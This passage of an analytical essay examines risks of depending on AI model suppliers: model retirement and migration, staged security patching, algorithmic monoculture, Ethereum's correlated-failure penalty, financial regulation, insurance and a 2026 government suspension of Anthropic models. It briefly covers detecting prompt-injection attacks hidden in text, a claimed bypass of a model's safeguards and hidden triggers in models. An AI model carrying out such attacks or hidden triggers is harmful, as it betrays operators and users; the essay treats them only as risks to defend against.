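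*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced a model in its question-answering service. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month, and about once a year Verint has to replace a model that is being withdrawn. Verint first rejected many models over bias, privacy, licensing or cost. Of the eleven left, two couldn't reliably produce the required output format, one was too slow, and Verint could not show that three others were at least as accurate as the old model. The other five passed, and Verint adopted two of them because its main choice could not process files. Three people also graded 146 answers by hand to find out how far to trust the automatic grading.

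An operator with three suppliers would have to replace a model whenever one of them withdrew it. If each model lasted a year, the operator would face a forced change every four months on average. But each change would affect only a third of the fleet, which matters because many developers miss the deadline. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied changes made to open-source applications in response to model withdrawals by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, though not all of those applications had stopped working.

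The changes were often small. The median application that only sent prompts to a model needed six new lines of code, compared with 63 for agents and 693 for applications with a fine-tuned model. These medians include some changes that weren't real migrations. In a smaller sample checked by hand, agents and other complex applications needed between 224 and 411 lines. Both figures probably understate the work of adding a supplier, because only 8% of the changes that named a new model switched to another company's. Testing takes the most work, but only 11% of the changes added any kind of test.

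Evidence on whether prompts need retuning for a new model is mixed. At Verint, the old prompt worked about as well on a new model as several prompts adapted for that model. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tested eleven models, using a prompt tuned for one model on another lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with the second model's ordinary prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that a prompt tuned for one model helped another in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. An operator can usually start with its existing prompt, but it can't assume that improvements made for one model will carry over to another.

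Safety instructions need more care. In *AEGIS* (2025), researchers tuned a prompt to help GPT-4.1-mini detect attacks hidden in text, and it caught 84% of them. The same prompt caught 98% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 39% on that model's smaller version and 15% on GPT-4.1-nano. These models are old, but the gap is wide enough that operators should test their defences on every model they add.

### More suppliers and less consistent answers

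A breach at any supplier can expose the company data that supplier receives. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of a breach each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach rises from 2% with one supplier to 5.9% with three. The expected number of exposed records stays the same if each supplier sees the records of only a third of the customers, but nearly triples if all three can read the whole customer database. Restricting each model to the data it needs therefore matters more in a mixed fleet.

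Models' outputs also differ in format, even when all of them are correct. Pan describes a comparison in which an engineer gave six models the same fifty prompts. When told to return only data in a standard format, one model added extra formatting characters about a third of the time and another nearly 40% of the time. One model added fields nobody had asked for. Software written for one model's output can fail on another's. An operator can add code that converts every model's replies into one format, but someone has to write and test it for each supplier.

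Differences in judgement are harder to remove. If one model approves an invoice and another rejects an identical one, the supplier whose invoice was rejected has a reasonable complaint. The company could send all of a supplier's invoices to the same model, so that each supplier's invoices are judged by one standard. It can't remove the differences between models entirely without losing the protection that diversity gives, because models that always made the same decisions would also make the same mistakes.

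### The cost of waiting for a security fix

Slow rollout costs little when an update only improves the agents' work. In the hypothetical fleet, a new version that cut failures from 1% to 0.8% would save $200,000 a year, so delaying it for four weeks would cost about $15,000.

A security fix is more urgent than other updates because attackers can exploit the flaw in every agent that hasn't received it. If the fix goes to 1%, 5% and 25% of the fleet for a day each, 99% of agents are exposed on the first day and 75% on the third. If attackers can reach a shared database through any one agent, the fix gives the database almost no protection until every agent has it.

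Releasing a fix can also help attackers find the flaw. In November 2026 Google reported that hackers were using language models to work out what flaw a security update repaired (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, so fast patching is only part of the defence.

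Attackers can exploit a flaw on the day its fix appears. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites, released an emergency update for two flaws that let outsiders take over a server. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, reported that criminals were already exploiting them. Even a one-day rollout would have been too slow for some sites.

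Quick fixes can also cause failures. On 17 November an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up as expected after patching for the PHP flaws. The agency said only that the failure happened during scheduled maintenance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a newspaper's report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives and the agency had privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes were to blame.

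Slow rollout alone does not always prevent failures. Microsoft traced its 11 November outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun deploying in the summer. None of these organisations said that the failures involved fleets of AI agents, but an operator patching such a fleet faces the same choice.

### Faster stages for urgent fixes

The best speed depends mainly on whether attackers are already using the flaw. In another invented example, an attack costs $1 million if the whole fleet is exposed, and proportionally less if part of it is. One fix in fifty is faulty, and a faulty fix that reaches every agent also costs $1 million. The operator can release the fix to everyone at once, or first hold it at 1%, 5% and 25% of the fleet for either an hour or a day each. The hour-long stages reveal half of the faulty fixes and the day-long stages reveal 99%. The table gives the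 expected loss, leaving out the small harm a faulty fix does before the operator stops it:

| Release | Flaw in use (5% chance of attack a day) | Flaw not in use (0.1% a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Hour-long stages | $15,600 | $10,100 |
| Day-long stages | $134,700 | $2,900 |

Rolling out a fix in day-long stages costs almost seven times as much as releasing it immediately if attackers are using the flaw, but about a seventh as much if they aren't. An operator that uses one speed for every fix will therefore choose badly in one of the two cases.

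CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, sets deadlines in a similar way. Its June directive (CISA, 2026) requires federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. The deadline depends on whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則,最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the deadlines as three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade. An agent operator could use the same criteria to decide how long each rollout stage should last.

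Shorter stages bring back some of the risk that staging was meant to remove. An hour is long enough to reveal a fix that crashes agents, but not one whose harm takes a day to appear. The fast route can also become the normal one. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft repaired about 1,400 security flaws in its October 2026 update, up from about 170 a year earlier. If staff mark most of those fixes as urgent, few changes will be observed for a full test period before wider release. CrowdStrike's content files had a permanent fast route of this kind before the 2024 crash.

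Operators can limit the danger by requiring a second person to approve each use of the fast route and by keeping a canary cohort, even if only for ten minutes. They can also send the fix first to the agents that read messages from outsiders, since those are the easiest to attack. This shortens the most dangerous exposure, but a faulty fix will then reach customers first. Cloudflare instead updates its least critical groups first.

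Operators can also block the attack while the fix goes through its normal stages. CISA's directive lets agencies disable a vulnerable system or take it off the internet instead of repairing it (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). An operator could similarly switch off the tool that an attack depends on, or filter out the messages that carry it. Cloudflare added filters against the PHP attacks on the day of the update. But adding a filter is also a hurried change, and Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began with a protective change of this kind.

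A mixed fleet can make a slow rollout less harmful. If an attack works on only one of three models, the operator can pause that model and test its fix for a week while the other two do the work. Each of the two would have to do 50% more work, so the operator has to pay for spare capacity in advance. Pausing a model doesn't help if the flaw is in software that all the agents use, which could include PHP.

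## Why buyers converge on one model, and what pushes back

An operator that mixes models pays the whole cost, but other companies share the benefit because fewer of them fail at once. So each buyer can have good reasons to choose the most popular model even if all buyers would be better off with more variety.

### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a simple model of hiring to show that a shared algorithm can leave its users worse off even if it never breaks down. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and neither can see how good the candidates are. Each firm ranks them using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than a human evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas two evaluators make separate mistakes.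 The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, of whom one is outstanding. In a new calculation with one version of their model, an evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 60.5% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring that candidate:

| | Firm uses its own evaluator | Firm uses the algorithm |
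|---|---|---|
| Other firm uses its evaluator | 44.2% | 46.5% |
| Other firm uses the algorithm | 43.0% | 43.9% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each firm's chance then falls from 44.2% to 43.9%.

When both firms use the algorithm, they both miss the outstanding candidate whenever it ranks that person last, which happens 12.3% of the time. When they use separate evaluators, the first firm to hire picks the wrong person 42.9% of the time. But the second firm then misses the outstanding candidate in only 27% of those cases, so both firms miss out 11.6% of the time.

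The trap exists only when the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. Above that range, both firms would gain by sharing the algorithm. Below it, a firm whose rival had the algorithm would do better to keep its evaluator. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one with three candidates, the people hired are worth about 4% less in total. In another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

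The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate. Some kinds of random error in the rankings break the first condition. With one kind, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and with another, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

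The model also assumes that the firms compete for the same people. When two companies process their own invoices, one company's correct answers don't make the other's worse, so sharing an AI model need not lower their average performance. Their main risk is failing at the same time.

### Larger markets and the applicants' side

Separate judgements become much more valuable to employers when there are many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied a market in which each firm makes an offer to every applicant whose score is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. If 25 firms score applicants independently, a strong applicant whom one firm underrates has 24 other chances, but if all the firms share one score, they all repeat its mistakes. With independent scoring, nearly all the jobs go to the strongest applicants as the number of firms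 grows, even if each firm's judgement is poor, as long as very large errors are rare enough.

But applicants are better off on average with the shared score. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one either way. An applicant who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take their favourite job. With separate scores, many applicants get offers only from firms they like less.

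Some applicants are still worse off under a shared score. Suppose a good applicant has a 60% chance of clearing the shared cutoff and getting their first choice, and a 40% chance of getting no job. If 25 firms score applicants separately and the applicant has a 10% chance at each, they have a 93% chance of at least one offer, but only a 10% chance of one from their favourite firm. An applicant who badly needs a job would prefer separate scores.

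Peng and Garg's result shows that counting people whom every firm rejects can exaggerate the harm of monoculture if the firms would have filled the same number of jobs anyway. Their model leaves out bias against particular groups, so the result is no defense of a shared algorithm that has such a bias. A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), calculates the largest loss of total welfare that firms' self-interested choices can cause in another model of hiring, and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk there. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

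### When competition rewards a different model

In some markets, a company earns more by being different. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, uses the word game Scattergories as an example. Players name, say, a fish beginning with S, and an answer scores only if nobody else gives it.

Suppose salmon and snapper are the only answers, and Bob's chatbot always answers salmon. Raghavan assumes that a player can change how often a chatbot gives each answer by rewording the request, but can't change which answer it gives more often. If Alice uses the same chatbot, she can get snapper at most half the time, so she scores at most half the time. A second chatbot that gives snapper more often would let her score every time. Even if 40% of its answers were invalid, she would score 60% of the time, so the less accurate chatbot would be the better choice.

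Raghavan studies a game in which players lose points when others give the same answer, and proves that stronger competition leads to more variety, but still less than would be best for the players as a group. A player who gives a popular answer has no reason to consider the points this takes from others. When language models played the game, the best model depended on how much competition it faced.

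This pressure applies to agents that write advertisements or design products, because customers value novelty. It hardly applies to agents that check invoices, because a correct decision is just as useful when another company makes the same one. Companies that choose different models to get different slogans could still be exposed to the same security flaw.

### What draws buyers to one supplier

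Quality is the simplest reason buyers converge on one model. If each company compares models on similar tasks and picks the best, many will pick the same one, much as routers do. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that companies are wary of long contracts in case another provider releases a better model. Avoiding long contracts makes switching easier but doesn't necessarily produce a mix of models, because a company may still move all its work to whichever model is currently best.

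Volume discounts also favour a single supplier. Suppose each of three suppliers takes 20% off the bill of any customer that spends more than $1 million a year. A company with $1.2 million of work at list prices would pay $960,000 to one supplier, but the full $1.2 million if it split the work equally among all three.

Integration makes it harder to leave a supplier. A company that has connected one supplier's agents to its records, trained its staff to use them and completed the security reviews would have to repeat much of that work for a second supplier. Consultants and software companies can also make the choice for their clients. If a payroll firm builds its product on one model, all its customers depend on that model and may not know it.

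The last reason is that a buyer who chooses a different model gets only part of the benefit. Suppose ten companies each do a tenth of an industry's work, all on model A, which has a 1% chance a year of a flaw that stops every agent using it. The harm is proportional to the square of the share of work that stops, reaching $1 billion if all of it stops, and the ten companies bear it equally. The expected harm is $10 million a year.

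One company could move to model B, which is equally safe and has unrelated flaws, at an extra cost of $500,000 a year. A failure of model A would then cost $810 million and a failure of model B $10 million. The expected harm drops to $8.2 million, ignoring the tiny chance that both fail. The company that moved receives only a tenth of the $1.8 million saving, or $180,000, so it loses money by moving.

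The ten companies together would do best if four of them moved, which would cost $2 million and reduce the expected harm by $4.8 million, but none has a reason to go first. A company that keeps working while its rivals are down may also win their customers, a private benefit that the example leaves out.

Counting suppliers is a poor way to measure how concentrated the work is, because one model may still do most of it. Separate products can also run on the same underlying model or cloud service, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. To measure concentration across an industry, a regulator would need to know which models each company uses and how much of its work each model does.

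### The suspension of Anthropic's newest models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic abruptly disabled both models for all customers.

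The government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos 5's safeguards, an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* traces the warning to an Amazon researcher and says the problem was in Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the method it was shown found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department eased the block about two weeks later. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

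This is the "Anthropic suspension" that the business press was still discussing in September. In *The case for keeping your AI options open*, Dunham (2026) reports that Michael Pelosi of Cohere, a rival developer, used it to argue that companies should control the off switch for their own AI. Cohere would gain if companies took that advice, but the risk is real. The suspension stopped every agent that used the models, and it didn't take a flaw in the models' answers to do so.

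The damage was probably limited because the models were so new. A researcher quoted in Ynetnews' *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test* lost access to one after using it for only a day and a half, with no warning and no date for its return. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so companies could go back to an older one if their prompts and tools still worked with it. A similar order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would have interrupted much more work.

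A staged rollout gives no protection against such an order, because the order reaches every agent at once. Having a second supplier does protect the buyer, unless the government restricts that one too. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation, told Axios that buyers would now expect future OpenAI and Google models to face the same risk. If those models do face it, American suppliers share a cause of failure that doesn't depend on how their models work. Chorzempa saw this as an advantage for open models, which a company can download and run on its own computers.

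### Ethereum's fine for failing together

Ethereum, a public blockchain, penalizes operators more when they fail together. Its operators, called validators, deposit ether, the network's currency, and vote on which transactions to add to a shared record. Each validator depends on two programs, called clients, one to process transactions and one to handle voting. Several independent teams write competing versions of each client from a common specification, so Ethereum resembles N-version programming, except that each validator chooses its own version.

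A block of transactions becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. If a client with less than a third of the deposits fails, the rest can still finalize blocks. If a client with more than a third fails, no new blocks become final. A client with more than two-thirds could finalize an incorrect block by itself.

Validators that sign contradictory votes lose part of their deposit, which is called slashing. Apart from a small initial fine, the loss depends on how many others Ethereum slashes within about 36 days:

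share of deposit lost = 3 × share of all deposits slashed, up to 100%

If the offenders together hold 1% of all deposits, each loses 3% of its deposit. Each loses 30% if they hold 10%, and everything if they hold a third. The group's total loss grows with the square of its share, as in Nardo's harm function with an exponent of 2.

This correlation penalty gives validators an incentive, though often a weak one, to choose a less popular client. Suppose every client has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a bug that causes contradictory votes. A validator using a client with 30% of the deposits would expect to lose 0.09% of its deposit a year, compared with 0.015% for a client with 5%. Validators earned roughly 3% on their deposits in 2025, so many would ignore the difference if the popular client were easier to run.

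Most bugs do not trigger this penalty. A validator that goes offline loses little more than the rewards it would have earned. Its losses grow only if validators holding more than a third of all deposits are offline. Blocks then stop becoming final, and the offline validators lose their deposits at an increasing rate until the others again hold two-thirds of the total.

Popular clients kept very large shares despite these rules. Prysm, a voting client, had about two-thirds of its market in early 2022, and Geth, a transaction client, had about four-fifths of its market at the start of 2024. In January 2024 a bug in Nethermind, a rival to Geth, stopped about 8% of validators. Campaigners pointed out what a similar bug in Geth would do, and some large staking companies, which run validators for their customers, began moving to other clients. By 2025 estimates put Geth's share at roughly half.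 A few companies ran so many validators that their decisions could change the mix of clients, and public pressure on them probably mattered as much as the penalty.

A later bug showed the benefit of smaller shares. On 4 December 2025, just after an upgrade, certain messages overloaded Prysm, which by then ran about a fifth of the validators. Participation in voting fell to about 75%, but blocks continued to become final because it stayed above two-thirds. Validators lost about 382 ether in rewards. If the same bug had hit Lighthouse, the most popular voting client, which ran about half the validators, blocks would have stopped becoming final.

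Ethereum clients written by separate teams can still share a weakness. In May 2023, unusual voting messages overloaded two of them, Prysm and Teku, and blocks twice stopped becoming final, the second time for about an hour.

Ethereum can fine validators automatically because its software can prove that two votes contradict each other, and every validator has already put down a deposit. Companies that run AI agents have put down no deposit, and it is harder to prove that their agents failed for the same reason. Regulators and insurers would have to create a similar incentive in other ways.

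### Financial rules on dependence

Financial regulators already ask firms about their dependence on suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Before signing a contract for an important technology service, a firm must consider whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier and weigh alternatives, such as using several. It also needs a plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its own business.

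DORA doesn't require a firm to use two models or limit how many firms can use the same model. A thousand banks could each write a sound exit plan and still all rely on one developer. If that developer failed, they might all try to move to the same alternative on the same day. Like a standby model, an exit plan helps when a service goes down but not when the service keeps giving wrong answers.

The law also lets European authorities directly oversee suppliers that the whole financial system depends on. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators overseeing a cloud company are more likely to find a problem with the computers that run a model than a flaw in the model's judgement.

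European Central Bank research published in November 2026 found that banks can be exposed to the same risks when they use the same technology, even for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. For example, if one bank uses a model to score loans and another uses it to detect fraud, a fault in the model could disrupt both.

### How insurers could price shared failure

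Insurers have a direct interest in whether their customers fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of its agents. Expected claims are $10 million a year, whether or not the losses are related. If the losses are independent, $50 million is enough to pay all claims in all but about one year in 1,900. If all 100 companies use one model and fail together, the insurer needs $1 billion to pay every claim.

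If holding that money ready cost 8% a year, the insurer would pay $4 million a year to cover the independent companies and $80 million to cover those that share a model. Adding the expected claims and dividing by the 100 companies gives a premium of $140,000 per company in the first case and $900,000 in the second. An insurer that charged less for an uncommon model would make buyers account for the risk they add to the group, much as Ethereum's penalty does.

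To set such prices, an insurer has to know which customers might fail together. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on this problem on 23 November 2026 (University of St.Gallen, *AI Resilience*, 2026). According to Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026), the report distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many companies depend on one supplier, model or piece of infrastructure, so a single disruption affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic, even if no common supplier has an outage.

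An insurer can reduce concentration by asking each customer which suppliers it uses. Correlation is harder to find, because a flaw shared by two developers' models may show up only in similar complaints or lawsuits against different companies.

The report sorts risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread:

| Zone | Kind of risk |
|---|---|
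| 1 | Limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover |
| 2 | Identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability or decision-making |
| 4 | Systemic risks whose scale and causes nobody can determine in advance |

The suspension of Anthropic's models would fit the second zone. A misjudgement shared by models from several developers could start in the third zone and move to the fourth as more companies adopted those models. The report suggests that governments and insurers may have to share the cost of the largest losses, as they already do in some countries for terrorism and natural disasters.

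The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It identifies ways losses could spread but, as Business Quarter notes, does not measure how often they do or what they cost, so an insurer could not use it to calculate a discount for using an uncommon model. Past claims may not help much either. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla warn, in a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review, that loss histories become unreliable when applied to systemic AI risk.

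Insurers can still act on what they know about concentration. Zurich's report advises companies to map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and to test whether they can override an AI system's decisions or switch to an alternative. An insurer could make such a test a condition of cover. So far, insurers have mainly changed the wording of their policies. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI. Other insurers exclude widespread events, which protects them but gives customers no discount for choosing a different model.

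### Security rules that reduce the choice

Some security policies leave buyers fewer models to mix. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work. Under that proposal, a contractor that used an American model alongside a Chinese one would have to drop the Chinese model or keep it out of government work.

Such a ban could still reduce the overall risk. An operator can't easily rule out a hidden trigger in a model, and a backup that leaks government data may be worse than no backup. The loss of variety may also be small, since models from different developers often fail on the same tasks.

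But the ban would remove one protection against government orders. A Chinese model that a contractor had already downloaded would have kept running through the June suspension. A contractor limited to services from American developers could lose several at once if the Commerce Department issued similar orders to each.
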